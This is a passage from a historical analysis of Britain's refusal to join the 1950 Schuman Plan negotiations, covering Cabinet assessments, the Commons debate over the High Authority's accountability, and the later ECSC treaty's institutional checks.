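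In the longer run, officials saw danger whether Britain joined or not. If it stayed out, a combined Franco-German industry would grow more efficient and could threaten Britain's export markets, and probably its home market too. They thought even unrestrained competition from Germany alone would do less damage.

If Britain joined, the outcome would depend on how the High Authority ran the pool. If Europe had more steel than it could sell and the Authority bought from each country in proportion to its capacity, Britain would gain, because the arrangement would work like the pre-war cartel and protect its mills from dumping. But if the Authority gave orders to the cheapest producer, steelmaking might gradually concentrate in the Ruhr, the Saar and Luxembourg, where easily worked coal lay close to iron ore and water transport. Britain's industry would then shrink, and its engineering firms would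 depend on foreign steel. Falling output would be particularly serious because steelworks have high fixed costs.

Coal worried the officials less. The pool would make it harder for Britain to win back its pre-war markets in Europe, but for the time being British exports were limited by how much coal the country could spare, not by demand. The officials worried more about coke exports, especially to Scandinavia.

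The officials also noticed that Britain could obstruct the plan. A customs-free zone for coal and steel would break the rule in trade treaties that a country must offer every partner its best tariff, so the plan needed a change to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which Britain could refuse to agree to. The officials thought refusing would be politically difficult without American support, even if ministers wanted to do it.

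They had no time to consider whether Britain should join. The committee of 2 June therefore set aside a fairly gloomy long-term forecast when it called the economic case inconclusive, though in that forecast both joining and staying out carried risks.

#### Defence and foreign policy

Military opinion was divided. On 11 May, Shinwell sent his colleagues two notes that the British Ministry of Defence (1950) had prepared from different standpoints. The Chiefs of Staff, who commanded the armed services, strongly favoured the French plan. They wanted West Germany inside the Western alliance and expected that some German rearmament, which France feared, would eventually be necessary. They thought international control of German coal and steel should convince the French that they no longer had to fear invasion. The chiefs saw no serious military disadvantage at first sight. They thought the full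 benefit might require British membership, but declined to give an opinion on whether Britain should join.

The ministry's civilian note dealt with that question, and its author was hostile. The author argued that if each council member had an equal vote, or a referee settled disputes, Britain would probably soon have to give up some of its steel markets to needier competitors. There might be good economic reasons for this, but a supranational body that closed uneconomic British plants could leave the country dependent on foreign supplies in wartime, when an enemy might overrun the continent. Even typewriter and sewing-machine factories mattered, in the author's view, because a government could quickly convert them to make munitions.

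Ministers and officials objected to the risk that Britain would be outvoted on decisions about a strategic industry. They would have had the same objection to an elected authority, and a promise to let Britain study the details first would not have removed it.

The Foreign Office also liked the plan but was wary of joining it. Kirkpatrick thought it solved a problem the French had been stuck on for years, how to treat Germany as an equal and still feel safe from it. He was prepared to see Britain make "a substantial economic sacrifice" for security in Germany. But he feared that membership would take Britain into Europe "beyond the point of no return", even if the pool turned out to be no more than a cartel. He preferred some form of consultation without full participation. He was also unsure whether France wanted Europe to become a third force between America and Russia, which he considered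 dangerous because Europe was too weak for the role.

By 19 May the diplomat Sir Roger Makins was advising Bevin, in *Note from Roger Makins to Ernest Bevin* (1950), that Britain could not accept the plan in principle because nobody knew what it would involve. He also cited Britain's geography and Commonwealth ties as reasons for caution. Still, he wanted Britain to be associated with the talks, hoping it could join the authority or have some link with it. If the French suggested an international study group, he told Bevin, Britain should answer that this would make the project lose momentum. A fortnight later France gave much the same reason for rejecting Britain's proposed meeting of ministers.

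Ministers on the Economic Policy Committee discussed the plan on 25 May, the day the French invitation arrived. The Cabinet minutes mention that meeting only as the last time the plan had come up before the exchange over the British paragraph. Monnet also wrote to Plowden about the High Authority on 25 May. Plowden attended the Cabinet meeting on 2 June, but Brook recorded no opinion from him.

### Did they expect the talks to fail?

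The papers from these weeks show that the British doubted the plan would work as the French intended. They do not show a belief that the Six could not succeed without Britain, though such a belief would help to explain the refusal. On 11 May the Treasury's drafters doubted that the Germans would, on reflection, accept French aims. They thought the detailed work might produce nothing stronger than a government-controlled cartel, which would remove most of the constitutional difficulties. Makins wrote that Britain would have to help the French out of "the mess into which they have landed themselves".

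None of them concluded that the plan would collapse if Britain stayed away. The Committee of Officials told ministers to consider that the others might go ahead, and saw "no need for cause for alarm" on economic grounds if they did. Bevin wanted Harvey to tell Schuman that France should proceed alone if it could not accept the British proposals.

The officials expected Britain to have a second chance. France had promised to keep Britain informed, and they thought refusing the French terms now was unlikely to shut Britain out of European discussions later. They did not estimate what Britain might lose by waiting. The paper of 11 May had raised the possibility that, if Sweden joined the pool and Britain did not, Britain would lose so much of its rich Swedish iron ore that it would have to join on disadvantageous terms. It considered Swedish membership unlikely, and the advice of 2 June does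 not mention the risk of a worse bargain later.

### If France had dropped its condition

Most of the Cabinet's stated reasons would have lost their force if France had let Britain into the talks without a declaration. Ministers could no longer have complained of an ultimatum or of having to accept a principle before they knew the details. They had feared that joining "with mental reservations" and then withdrawing would damage relations with France, but a government that had openly promised nothing could have withdrawn with less damage. American opinion was already a reason to attend, and suspicion of French motives had not stopped Bevin from proposing a meeting of ministers. Britain had offered on 31 May to take part on almost exactly these terms, so it would very probably have gone to Paris.

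Britain's delegates would then have learned how the pool would treat British industry, exports and jobs. The May estimates suggest they would have wanted an arrangement that shared out the market in bad years and protected British mills. The French, however, had described their plan as the opposite of a cartel. Britain might still have won concessions on this, particularly since other countries also had weak industries to protect. Nothing in the economic papers ruled out membership altogether.

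The Commonwealth objection can be tested more directly, because the Cabinet asked Gordon Walker to look into it. He reported on 3 July in the *Memorandum by the Secretary of State for Commonwealth Relations on the implications* (1950). Other Commonwealth governments had agreed in January that Britain's policy in Western Europe need not conflict with its traditional links to them. He thought a supranational authority would disturb them, because they might fear for their supplies of British steel and machinery, and because it would suggest that Britain was moving towards a European federation. He expected sharper reactions from Australia and New Zealand than from Canada and South Africa, and he expected the Asian members to care more about capital goods than about European politics.

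He was predicting these reactions more than reporting them, though he had received comments from British representatives in the Commonwealth capitals. But he concluded that the Commonwealth gave Britain no reason to stay out of a coal and steel scheme as such, provided that governments kept the final responsibility.

Officials had by then designed such a scheme, in a report attached to another Cabinet paper, C.P. (50) 128. They proposed an international authority that would be mainly advisory, with mandatory powers only in a few matters to which nobody was likely to object. Each country could also keep the right to protect specialised production vital to its defence, which would have met part of the Ministry of Defence's concern. Gordon Walker thought most Commonwealth governments would find British association with the scheme helpful.

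If France had dropped its demand for a prior commitment, sovereignty would have been the only remaining reason to refuse. On 2 June officials had left open "some surrender" of sovereignty, but within weeks they were recommending an authority to which Britain would surrender very little. Without the French demand, British delegates would probably have gone to Paris and asked the Six to adopt something like this scheme.

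## The argument in Parliament over an unelected authority, June and July 1950

The Cabinet refused the French text on 2 June mainly because ministers would not commit themselves before they knew the details. When the Commons debated the refusal on 26 and 27 June, ministers repeated that objection and added that the High Authority would decide the future of British pits and steelworks while British voters had no way to hold it responsible. Fuller information from Paris would have met the first objection, but meeting the second would also have required France to change who controlled the Authority.

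The Conservative and Liberal leaders jointly moved that Britain should join the talks on the same condition as the Dutch, keeping its freedom of action if the plan proved impracticable. Cripps moved an amendment in which he welcomed Schuman's initiative but maintained that Britain could not take part on terms that committed it in advance to a pool and a binding authority. The amendment, which Hansard prints in full, does not mention elections or democracy. Members therefore voted on the Cabinet's original reason for refusing, although much of the argument was about the new objection that the authority would be unelected.

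### Who would answer for a closed coalfield

Cripps gave the clearest version of the democratic objection on the first day. According to Hansard, he listed the questions a government would have to settle before it accepted the plan's principles, which covered access to raw materials, access to markets, prices and capital spending. On capital spending, he pointed out that Britain was already closing uneconomic pits and opening others. He asked whether it should leave such choices to a supranational body that could put "a whole coalfield or steel centre" out of production "without any social or political responsibility". He called this "a dangerous echo" of shipbuilding between the wars, probably meaning the 1930s, when a company set up by the shipbuilders bought yards to close them.

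The unelected National Coal Board could also close a pit, but a minister answered for it in the Commons. John Hynd, a Labour member from Sheffield, reminded the House that MPs had complained for months about how little control they had over the nationalised industries, even though they could question a minister. Opposition members shouted that ministers did not answer the questions, and Hynd conceded "certain limitations". With the High Authority, he said, there would be no minister to ask. His comparison was sound, but the heckling suggests that he was defending a fairly weak form of accountability.

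Cripps also thought the Authority would see only part of the consequences of its decisions. Britain paid for essential imports with exports, including steel and steel goods. If the Authority reduced Britain's share of markets outside Europe, it would not know how this affected imports or be responsible for the effect. A right of appeal would not have solved this problem, because the Authority's mandate would cover only two industries, while a government had to weigh every industry.

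On 27 June, Maurice Edelman, Labour member for Coventry North, attacked the Authority's promised independence. He liked the plan's purpose, and had warned in an article, which Eden had quoted, that the plan would almost certainly fail without British help. But he asked where anyone would find people "so free from national associations, so free from economic prejudice" that they could run a great industry without democratic control. In practice, he said, they would have personal, national and perhaps commercial ties, and would be "an oligarchy imposed on Europe". He dismissed the proposed United Nations observer, who he said might be a delegate from Guatemala with no connection to steel.

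Newspapers were by then reporting that Monnet had suggested a special parliamentary assembly to supervise the Authority. Edelman doubted that an assembly "scraped up" to review a whole year's work in a short session would have the skill or the political weight to prevent abuse. He may have been right, but the newspaper reports suggest that the French were already trying to meet the objection to an unelected authority.

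Attlee closed the debate that evening with the same argument, saying he would not hand the country's most important economic resources to a body that was undemocratic and responsible to nobody. John Strachey, the secretary of state for war, attacked the plan in harsher terms in a speech at Colchester on 1 July and defended the speech in the Commons on 11 July.

#### The replies

Robert Boothby, a Conservative who was active in the European Movement, asked whether the points on Cripps's list were not all suitable for negotiation. Clement Davies, the Liberal leader, then interrupted Cripps to say that the negotiators would surely discuss the Authority's powers and could limit them. Cripps answered that the precise powers were "quite another point". He was right that the French had closed the question of whether a supranational body was the right way to pool coal and steel at all. But his best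 example, that the Authority might close a coalfield, was about its powers, and a treaty could have withheld that power.

Lord Dunglass, who became prime minister in 1963 as Sir Alec Douglas-Home, reminded Hynd that Parliament would have to ratify any treaty. This was a good reply to the complaint about prior commitment but a weaker one to the democratic objection, since Parliament would vote once on the whole scheme and have no say over what the Authority did afterwards.

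Eden said the Conservatives would enter talks meant to produce an authority with binding powers, provided that they "were satisfied with the conditions and the safeguards". He wanted to know whether governments could appeal and to whom, and whether votes would reflect each country's output, which would favour Britain. He also asked whether the Authority would control the size of domestic production. He thought Labour members exaggerated the danger that the other countries would gang up on Britain.

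Several Conservatives argued that staying out would not protect British jobs. Quintin Hogg, the member for Oxford, said that the threat came from continental output and from lower German and French wages, and that a refusal to join would not close a single foreign mill. Colonel Lancaster, who knew the subject thoroughly, according to a Labour opponent, made the same argument about coal. Britain sold coking coal to Belgium, the Netherlands and Denmark, and steam coal to France and Italy. If the Six put up trade barriers, Britain might lose those customers. Men who had spent their lives in the export trade had told Lancaster that the danger was real.

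On this argument, decisions in Paris or Luxembourg could close a British pit whether Britain joined or not. Outside the pool, a minister would still answer to the Commons for the closure but would have had no say in the decisions that caused it. Labour speakers did not really address this. Cripps came closest when he promised that Britain would try to join or associate itself with whatever the Six agreed.

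Few of the speakers had direct experience of the industries at stake. Ellis Smith, a Labour member from Stoke-on-Trent, complained on the second afternoon that his party's speakers so far had included three lawyers, "but not one miner, not one engineer and not one steelworker".

### Federation, safeguards or a veto

Cripps doubted that a supranational authority could work in democratic countries unless "complete political federation" came first. He also said a federation limited to Western Europe was incompatible with Britain's ties to the Commonwealth and the Atlantic countries. Together, these statements left very little room for the Authority, whatever details the French supplied. They also fit awkwardly with the government's assurance to Paris that it did not exclude the principle.

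Richard Crossman, the Labour member for Coventry East, expected the Authority to consist of twelve men whose decisions would bind governments. He argued that only a European parliament above them could make them answerable, and French supporters of the plan openly regarded it as a step towards one. He concluded that a democrat who accepted the Authority had to accept federation, and he challenged the Conservative opposition to say whether they did.

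Churchill ruled out British membership of a European federation on 27 June. Boothby said the same day that he had always told the European Movement that Britain, as the centre of the Commonwealth, could not join one. Eden instead stressed that the Six had not made federation a condition of the talks. Hogg described the plan as a limited experiment that its members could end if it failed.

Crossman had found a gap in the Conservative position, since the party would accept an authority with binding powers but not the parliament that might control it. Eden's safeguards offered a different kind of control, through limits in the treaty, a right of appeal and rules on voting. Britain already relied on this kind of control for its judges, who were unelected and took no instructions from ministers. It is better suited to a body that applies rules than to one that chooses which steelworks should expand.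 In June 1950 nobody yet knew how much of the High Authority's work would be of each kind.

Some Labour members proposed versions of the Authority that they could support. Edelman wanted it to represent employers, trade unions, consumers and governments. Ronald Mackay, the federalist member for Reading North, wanted to make it responsible to the Council of Europe. The Council's assembly would put forward proposals, and might become a properly representative house in five or ten years. The Committee of Ministers would decide unanimously, so a British minister could stop any closure in Britain. This would have solved the democratic problem by restoring the national veto, which Monnet wanted to escape.

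Hynd suggested the method of the International Labour Organisation, whose members jointly adopt conventions on working conditions. Each government is then obliged only to put the convention before its own parliament. Crossman asked for an executive free from daily government interference but responsible to some democratic body. He urged ministers to send Paris a concrete proposal quickly, because he feared France and Germany would sign a treaty that shut Britain out for good.

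The two sides drew opposite lessons from the negotiations over the European Payments Union, which Western European governments were about to set up to settle trade debts among themselves. Cripps said the governments had agreed only because each knew that the talks could fail and so had to compromise. If a supranational body had imposed a scheme by majority vote, he said, Britain would have had to leave. David Eccles, the Conservative member for Chippenham, replied that Britain had used its freedom to strip out every useful provision for joint consultation on credit policy, leaving only an automatic method of settling balances. Both accounts could be true, because a veto made it easier for Britain to stay in and also limited what the members could do together.

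### Eden's comparison with atomic energy

Eden argued that Labour had already accepted a far stronger authority. In November 1945 Attlee agreed a joint declaration with the American and Canadian governments that led to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The commission worked on a plan for an international authority that would own and run dangerous nuclear plants, license research and inspect for secret work. "What more truly supranational authority could there possibly be?" Eden asked. The British government had supported the plan, as had every other government involved except the Soviet Union and Ukraine. The Russians had objected that it would mean surrendering sovereignty. Eden preferred to call it a fusion of sovereignty, much as the French had described their own plan on 30 May.

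Cripps answered that the atomic authority was "an inter-governmental body, not a supra-national body at all". Governments could instruct their representatives on it, whereas Schuman wanted six or nine people whom governments would appoint but could not direct.

The distinction mattered for the democratic objection, because a British representative under instructions would have answered to a minister whom the Commons could question. But Cripps was describing how the atomic authority would reach its decisions, while Eden was describing its powers. It would have owned nuclear fuel and sent inspectors into member countries. A government that disliked a decision would have had to accept it, as it would under the Schuman Plan.

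Cripps could have made a better reply. The Soviet Union had blocked the atomic plan, so Britain had never had to obey the authority it supported. Nuclear plants also employed very few people in the 1940s, while whole districts lived off coal and steel. A government could consistently accept strong international control over a new and extremely dangerous technology and refuse it over two old industries on which millions depended. But that argument would have rested on what was at stake in each case, and Cripps would have had to give up the claim that a supranational authority was unacceptable in principle.

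Eden and Davies also quoted Attlee against himself. In a 1939 speech he had called for an international authority superior to individual states, with power over economic as well as political matters, and said that "Europe must federate or perish". On 13 June 1950, in his statement on the French plan, he had said that the Atlantic community would require its members to surrender "in an unprecedented degree" their ability to do as they pleased. The 13 June statement was harder to explain away than the 1939 speech, which he had made before he had to govern. He could still have answered that the Atlantic allies were pooling resources by agreement among governments.

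### Labour's pamphlet *European Unity*

The government also had to explain a pamphlet by its own party. Labour's National Executive Committee, which ran the party between annual conferences, published *European Unity* just before Attlee's statement of 13 June. Hugh Dalton, the minister of town and country planning, presented it at a press conference. Arthur Greenwood, a senior Labour member who accepted his share of responsibility for the text, told the House that the party had never discussed European union at a full conference, and that after the first session of the Council of Europe's assembly in 1949 the Executive wanted to set out its general ideas.

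In the pamphlet, the Executive supported close co-operation in Western Europe but tied full economic union to socialist planning. It argued, roughly, that countries could not merge their economies without common economic policies, which required a joint plan. The plan would be worthless unless the basic industries in each country had to fit their investment into it, and the Executive was convinced that "nothing less than public ownership can ensure this fully". It said many European governments had shown neither the will nor the ability to plan. It therefore expected a supranational body to have a majority hostile to socialism, perhaps permanently, and held that no socialist party could surrender important policies to it. The Executive concluded that the peoples of Europe did not want "a supra-national authority to impose agreements", but needed machinery to carry out agreements they had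 reached freely.

This argument was coherent, but it differed from the one the government had given the French. On 3 June the government had said it would neither accept nor reject the plan's principles in advance. Ten days later its own party appeared to have rejected the main principle. Hogg argued that either the pamphlet did not represent government policy, or ministers had been insincere when they told the French that they did not exclude a binding authority.

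Attlee called the pamphlet's timing unfortunate and, by Eden's account, indignantly denied that ideology had any influence on British foreign policy. Eden asked how the prime minister could have failed to know that the pamphlet was coming. Eden had read about it in the *Observer* the previous Sunday, under large headlines that called it the Labour government's greatest pronouncement on foreign policy since the war. John Maclay, who sat with the opposition, pointed out that Attlee was a member of the committee that issued it. Henry Strauss, a Conservative, quoted the *New Statesman*, a Labour-leaning weekly, which had suggested that the pamphlet revealed what Attlee "really means" as party leader without committing him as prime minister to all its conclusions.

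Maclay attended a conference in Paris from 12 to 14 June with people from 23 countries. He said that French disappointment over the refusal was fading when he arrived, and that some people thought Schuman might have asked for too much. Then news arrived of Dalton's press conference, followed by Attlee's explanation, which people laughed at. He said the French press concluded that it was almost a relief to know where Britain stood. Eccles described the same change of mood in Strasbourg. Both men opposed the government, and Maclay gave no examples when Michael Foot, a Labour member, pressed him for the actual French headlines. But Paul Hoffman, the American in charge of Marshall aid, had also reacted angrily at first, though two Labour speakers claimed that he withdrew his criticism once he had read the whole text.

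The pamphlet cannot have caused the talks to fail, because it appeared more than a week after the two governments had published their separate communiqués. Maclay argued that the French had sensed this kind of thinking all along, and Harvey's report of their reaction to Labour's delegation in Copenhagen gives his claim some support. But the pamphlet made the official explanation of the refusal harder to believe.

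Cripps defended the pamphlet as a party document. Labour had definite economic beliefs and could publish them, he said, as the Conservatives published theirs. But he said the pamphlet had "no relation whatever to present Government policy", because a government had to deal with Europe as it was, and European governments did not agree about economics. The Cabinet papers of May and June support him, since ministers and officials gave other reasons for the refusal in private. MPs could not see those papers in 1950 and had good reason to be suspicious.

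### What the Dutch had reserved

The opposition's motion depended on the Dutch example. If the Netherlands could join the talks with a right to withdraw, Britain could apparently have done the same, and the quarrel over prior commitment would have been unnecessary.

Eden and Cripps read out different versions of a Dutch reservation. In Eden's version, the Dutch could go back on their acceptance if applying the principles raised "serious objections in practice". Cripps quoted what he called the original Dutch acceptance, which reserved the right to withdraw if the principles proved "impossible to translate into practice". He also read a sentence that he accused Eden of omitting, in which the Dutch recognised that the French communiqué involved accepting certain principles. He concluded that the Netherlands had accepted a supranational authority and kept only the right to decide that it could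 not be made to work, whereas Britain wanted to discuss whether it should exist.

The two wordings would have had different effects if the negotiators had designed a workable authority with the power to close pits in South Wales. Under Cripps's wording, a country that had accepted the principle would have had no stated ground for withdrawing, because the scheme could clearly operate. Under Eden's, it could have called the closures a serious objection in practice and withdrawn.

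The opposition weakened its case by drafting its motion around the narrower idea, which reserved freedom of action if the plan proved "not to be practicable". On the second day Sydney Silverman, a Labour member, argued that nobody needs a right to withdraw from an impracticable plan, because nobody can carry it out. The danger, he said, was an authority that turned out to be "only too practicable and undesirable". He was right about the motion, but his argument does not work against the reservation Eden had read.

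Any country could have refused to sign the final treaty, so the reservation mattered only because it would have let a government leave without breaking its word. Cripps thought Britain could not honestly use it, because ministers did not accept the principle and accepting with a reservation would only have disguised a refusal. The French could later have accused them of breaking a promise or wrecking the talks.

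Hogg resented the word "camouflage" and insisted that the Conservatives would have accepted the aim sincerely. Edward Heath, who took Britain into the Communities as prime minister in 1973, argued in his first Commons speech that Cripps had confused an objective with a principle. The final French text asked governments to adopt an "objective", and Heath said a government could pursue one for as long as its own principles allowed and then withdraw. Major Legge-Bourke, a Conservative who opposed the whole plan, agreed with the government that accepting the aim meant accepting the principle. Morrison and Younger had read the word "aim" in the same way at Bevin's bedside.

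#### Whether Britain was too big to withdraw

Cripps also doubted that France would have given Britain the Dutch terms. He argued that the talks could survive the withdrawal of the Netherlands, which had one-fortieth of Western Europe's coal, but not that of Britain, which had half. Crossman said more bluntly that the Dutch were small enough to back out and Britain was too big. Richard Adams, another Labour member, added that the Dutch had done two-thirds of their pre-war trade within Europe, while Britain did two-thirds of its trade elsewhere.

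Eden replied that Britain's size was an advantage, because a country's influence over the terms would grow with its contribution to the pool, and the smallest contributors had the most to fear. This was also true, since British delegates could have got a great deal by threatening to leave. That gave Britain a good reason to go to Paris, but it gave Monnet an equally good reason to keep Britain out until it had committed itself.

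Churchill interrupted Cripps to ask whether the French had not said they would accept the terms of the motion. Cripps denied that the government had received any such message. Neither side could settle the question, because the government had never offered Paris the Dutch formula. Instead, it had proposed its own paragraph on 31 May, in which it did not accept the principle at all.

On 27 June, Churchill argued that Britain could join the talks and still refuse anything it disliked. Julian Amery, a Conservative, had made the same point the night before, when a Labour member asked whether he liked to buy pigs in a poke. Amery answered that he would go to the market with money in his pocket and bring it home if he did not like the animal. Eccles warned that a government that could not climb the first two steps of Schuman's ladder would find twenty steps harder.

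Cripps replied, reasonably, that a British delegation that rejected the principle would have had to reopen it in Paris after France and Germany had already agreed on it. Arguing about it in front of the Germans might have destroyed the agreement that Britain claimed to welcome. This explains why the government could sincerely want the plan to succeed and still stay away, but it is a less convincing reply to Eden, who proposed to accept the principle and argue only about conditions.

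### Two charges of inconsistency

Labour members accused the Conservatives of accepting from foreigners the control of industry that they had fought at home. Geoffrey Bing, the Labour member for Hornchurch, drew the best evidence from a speech Oliver Lyttelton had made for the Conservatives against the bill to nationalise steel on 9 May 1949, exactly a year before Schuman's announcement. Lyttelton had objected that a state monopoly would be bigger and more powerful than any private combination, that consumers would have no protection, that exports would suffer and that the bill contained no plan for production. Bing argued that each objection applied with more force to an authority that would run the industries of several countries. He said the Conservatives thought it wrong to put steel in the hands of the British people but right to give it to the kind of men who had run the old cartels.

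Eden replied that the plan did not touch ownership, and Churchill later made the same point. The French declaration supports this. A private steel company would have kept its shareholders and directors under the High Authority but lost them under Labour's Act. Eden and Churchill could therefore oppose state ownership and accept public regulation without contradiction.

Eccles went further and argued that a Conservative who wanted few controls at home had a reason to want strong institutions abroad. He reasoned that free economies were vulnerable to slumps that began in other countries. If the British government tried to spend its way out of one, as the economist John Maynard Keynes had recommended, the country would run out of foreign currency to pay for imports. Britain could protect itself with controls at home, which Eccles regarded as socialism, or it could work with other governments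 to prevent slumps, which required international institutions with considerable powers.

Still, Lyttelton had objected mainly to the size of the monopoly, the helplessness of the consumer and the risk to exports, not to ownership. These fears applied to a powerful European authority whoever owned the steelworks. The Conservatives needed to explain why safeguards would cure these faults there when they had not trusted them to do so in Britain.

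Hynd added that many Conservatives had come to the idea very recently. In December 1948 Churchill had asked for a European assembly "without executive power". In April 1950 Boothby had attacked two small orders cutting import duties, one of them on lenses for lighthouses, because they weakened the protection on which he thought British prosperity rested. Boothby, however, had consistently supported organised markets, though hardly free ones. In 1928 he had urged the Commons to seek an agreement with Germany on coal markets and prices, after German industrialists told him they wanted a European coal and steel group under British leadership and political control.

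Legge-Bourke was the only Conservative speaker on the first day who fully escaped the charge. He said that he had opposed state control of British industry and that he deplored international control even more.

The opposition charged in turn that Labour would have accepted the same authority from socialist governments. Eden cited a resolution that Labour's conference had approved at Scarborough in 1948. It called for a United Socialist States of Europe in which "supra-national agencies", rather than national governments, would allocate coal, steel, timber and other goods. Fenner Brockway, a Labour member, interrupted to stress that the resolution had also demanded socialised industries, and Eden thanked him for confirming his point. Dalton, who had wound up the 1948 debate, answered "Wait and see" when asked at his June 1950 press conference whether Labour would have treated a socialist proposal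 differently.

The resolution weakens the democratic objection in particular. In the passage Eden read, the delegates did not ask whom the agencies would answer to, yet two years later some of the same people found an unelected authority intolerable. This strongly suggests that part of the Labour Party cared less about the lack of elections than about the policies an unelected body would follow.

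Labour speakers did not entirely deny this. Arthur Irvine, a Liverpool MP, said the best chance of European unity would come from "like-minded Socialist Governments". He would accept a high authority if it first bound itself to expand production when a recession threatened and to shut inefficient plants instead of protecting them. Crossman said he was for the plan in so far as it led to democratic socialism. He then asked whether a Conservative government would have signed before negotiating if a French socialist had offered to pool Europe's industries on condition that every country nationalised them. Eden answered that Schuman had imposed no condition about ownership, so the two cases were not parallel. Crossman's more general point still holds, since any party would hesitate to bind itself to a body it expected its opponents to control.

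Hogg thought that elections would change governments on both sides of the Channel, so a union that depended on every member having the same politics could not last. If Labour wanted a planned European economy, he argued, it needed common institutions first and could then argue for its policies inside them. This was a strong argument against the pamphlet, but it applied less well to the Cabinet, which would probably have refused a blank commitment to a socialist bloc for the same reasons it refused Schuman's. The charge of partisanship was true of the party's Executive and some backbenchers, but there is little evidence that partisanship explains the refusal.

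### The divisions

Cripps had announced that the government would treat the opposition's motion as a vote of censure, although Hogg insisted that it contained no word of censure and that ministers could accept it without disgrace. A defeat could therefore have brought down the Labour government, which had an overall majority of only five. On the evening of 27 June the House rejected the motion by 20 votes and then carried Cripps's amendment by 13.

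Both margins were larger than Labour's majority, so the opposition had not voted at full strength. Legge-Bourke had told the House the day before that he could not support his own party's motion, because he did not want Britain in the talks at all. He also said he would vote against the government's amendment, because it welcomed the French plan. If other Conservatives thought as he did, that would help explain why the government's lead was smaller in the second vote.

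## The treaty made without Britain and the association agreement of 1954

The Six opened their talks in Paris a week before the Commons voted. British officials had designed an alternative by the start of July, the mainly advisory authority in C.P. (50) 128, but ministers kept it back, in line with Attlee's statement that Britain would not put one forward. By mid-July ministers and officials had agreed instead to let the Six finish and then look for a way to associate Britain with the result.

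### The Conservative plan at Strasbourg

The Conservatives, in opposition, were free to publish their own plan. On 8 August 1950 ten members of the Council of Europe's Consultative Assembly, eight of them British, tabled one at Strasbourg. The Assembly consisted of national parliamentarians and could only advise governments. *International control of the European coal and steel industries (Schuman Plan)* (Boothby, Eccles and colleagues, 1950) proposed a single market in coal and steel, with governments removing tariffs, quotas, subsidies and discriminatory freight rates on an agreed timetable. Macmillan and Duncan Sandys signed the motion, and Sandys negotiated Britain's association agreement four years later.

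The signatories went as far as Schuman on trade but differed from him over who would control the authority. A committee of ministers, with one vote for each country, would appoint the authority's members from employers, trade unions and consumers. Votes in the authority would be proportional to each country's production and consumption, and a simple majority would decide. If all seven countries had joined, Britain's members would have held nearly half the votes on coal, since Britain mined about as much as the Six together, and roughly a third on steel.

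During the first five years, a member could appeal to the ministers against a decision that harmed its country's basic economic, social or strategic policy. The ministers could then confirm the decision only by a two-thirds vote. If it affected one country alone, that country's minister could veto it. The CVCE summary, in which any country could veto a decision it thought harmful, is therefore too broad. A British minister could have vetoed an order that concerned only a Welsh coalfield, but to block a plan to cut steel output in several countries, he would have needed two of the other six ministers to vote with him.

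Under the plan, firms that gained when a less efficient works shut would pay a levy to soften the effects of the closure. If the authority cut a country's output, the government could buy and stockpile the difference, but it could not sell the stock for five years without the authority's agreement. A country could leave the scheme on twelve months' notice.

These terms would have met most of the objections Cripps had raised about coalfields in June. A minister could have stopped the worst decisions and explained himself to the Commons. But West Germany would have had the same rights, so it could have appealed against limits on its steelworks or left after a year. France had proposed the pool to constrain German industry.

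The Spectator's *Schuman and Soda* welcomed the scheme, which Eccles had drawn up, as a way to dilute an "over-strong draught". Deschamps records that Monnet and Schuman condemned it and that it soon failed. The Assembly did not adopt the scheme's machinery, but its final text was more favourable to the absent producers than the committee's draft. Philip presented that draft on 23 August, and it asked the Six only to make it possible for others to join later (*International authority for the control of coal and steel*, 1950). Three days later the members added a call for a renewed effort "forthwith" to find terms that would let all the principal producers take part fully (Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, *International Authority for the control of Coal and Steel*, 1950). The Six carried on without reopening the terms.

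### Who could remove the High Authority

The Six signed their treaty in Paris on 18 April 1951. The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (CVCE, 1951) sets out four main institutions in a hundred articles. Schuman's declaration had described only the High Authority and an unspecified means of appeal. The negotiators added an Assembly of parliamentarians, a Council with one minister from each government, and a Court of seven judges. By July 1950 the Dutch were arguing that ministers should have the final decision, at least where defence needs affected production. This suggests that a country inside the talks could challenge the Authority's independence even after signing the communiqué.

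The High Authority had nine members, at most two from any country. For the first six years the governments chose eight of them by agreement, and the eight elected the ninth. A government that disliked what the members did could not recall them before their terms ended. The Court could remove a member for a "gross fault", but only if the High Authority or the Council asked it to.

Under Article 24, the Assembly debated the High Authority's general report each year and could force all nine of the Authority's members to resign by passing a motion of censure on the report. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of the whole Assembly. With 78 delegates, that meant 52 votes if everyone voted and never fewer than 40.

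The delegates were members of national parliaments, unless a country chose to elect them directly. France, West Germany and Italy each had 18 seats, and Britain would presumably have had as many. A Labour member from a mining district could then have questioned the High Authority, which had to answer. Hynd had complained in June 1950 that there would be nobody to ask, and the treaty largely met that complaint.

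It met Cripps's complaint less well. The Assembly could punish the High Authority for a bad year, but it could not reverse a decision or dismiss an individual member. Forty or more delegates from several countries would also have had to care enough about a British coalfield to vote out the whole High Authority. Edelman's doubts about an assembly that reviewed a year's work in one short session were reasonable on this point. The treaty allowed extra sessions if a majority of delegates requested them, but Article 24 tied the motion of censure to the annual report.

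Alfred Robens, who spoke for Labour when the Commons debated the association agreement in February 1955, said the Assembly had no legislative power but its influence on the High Authority's policy was growing rapidly (Hansard, 1955). He had followed the Community for some years and had visited Luxembourg, where the High Authority worked. Although he praised the Assembly, his party had no intention of joining it.

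### What governments could block

The High Authority needed different levels of consent for different decisions. For some, it only had to consult the Council. It could set maximum prices, and minimum prices in a crisis, even if every minister objected. It could ban cartels and forbid mergers. It could tax coal and steel production at up to 1 per cent of average value, but needed a two-thirds majority in the Council to go higher. No British minister mentioned taxation in the June debate, although it would have been one of the best examples to support the democratic objection.

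The High Authority needed a majority in the Council to impose production quotas in a slump or to restrict exports outside the Community during a shortage. Every minister had to agree to upper and lower limits on members' tariffs against the rest of the world, to loans for projects outside coal and steel that would help the two industries, and, under Article 95, to any necessary action by the High Authority that the treaty had not foreseen.

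Article 95 was relevant to Attlee's fear of an authority responsible to nobody, because it let any one government stop the High Authority from taking new powers. Amendments also needed ratification by every member state, apart from limited adjustments to the Authority's existing powers. A government's veto was weaker during shortages. Ministers had to agree unanimously on how to share out scarce coal and steel, but if they failed, the High Authority divided the supply among the countries itself. A British veto would therefore have left the decision to the High Authority.

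### Who could take it to court

A member state or the Council could ask the Court to annul a decision. They had to show that the High Authority had acted outside its competence, broken an important rule of procedure, violated the treaty or abused its power. Firms could sue on the same grounds over decisions that concerned them individually, but they could challenge a general rule only if they claimed it was an abuse of power that affected them.

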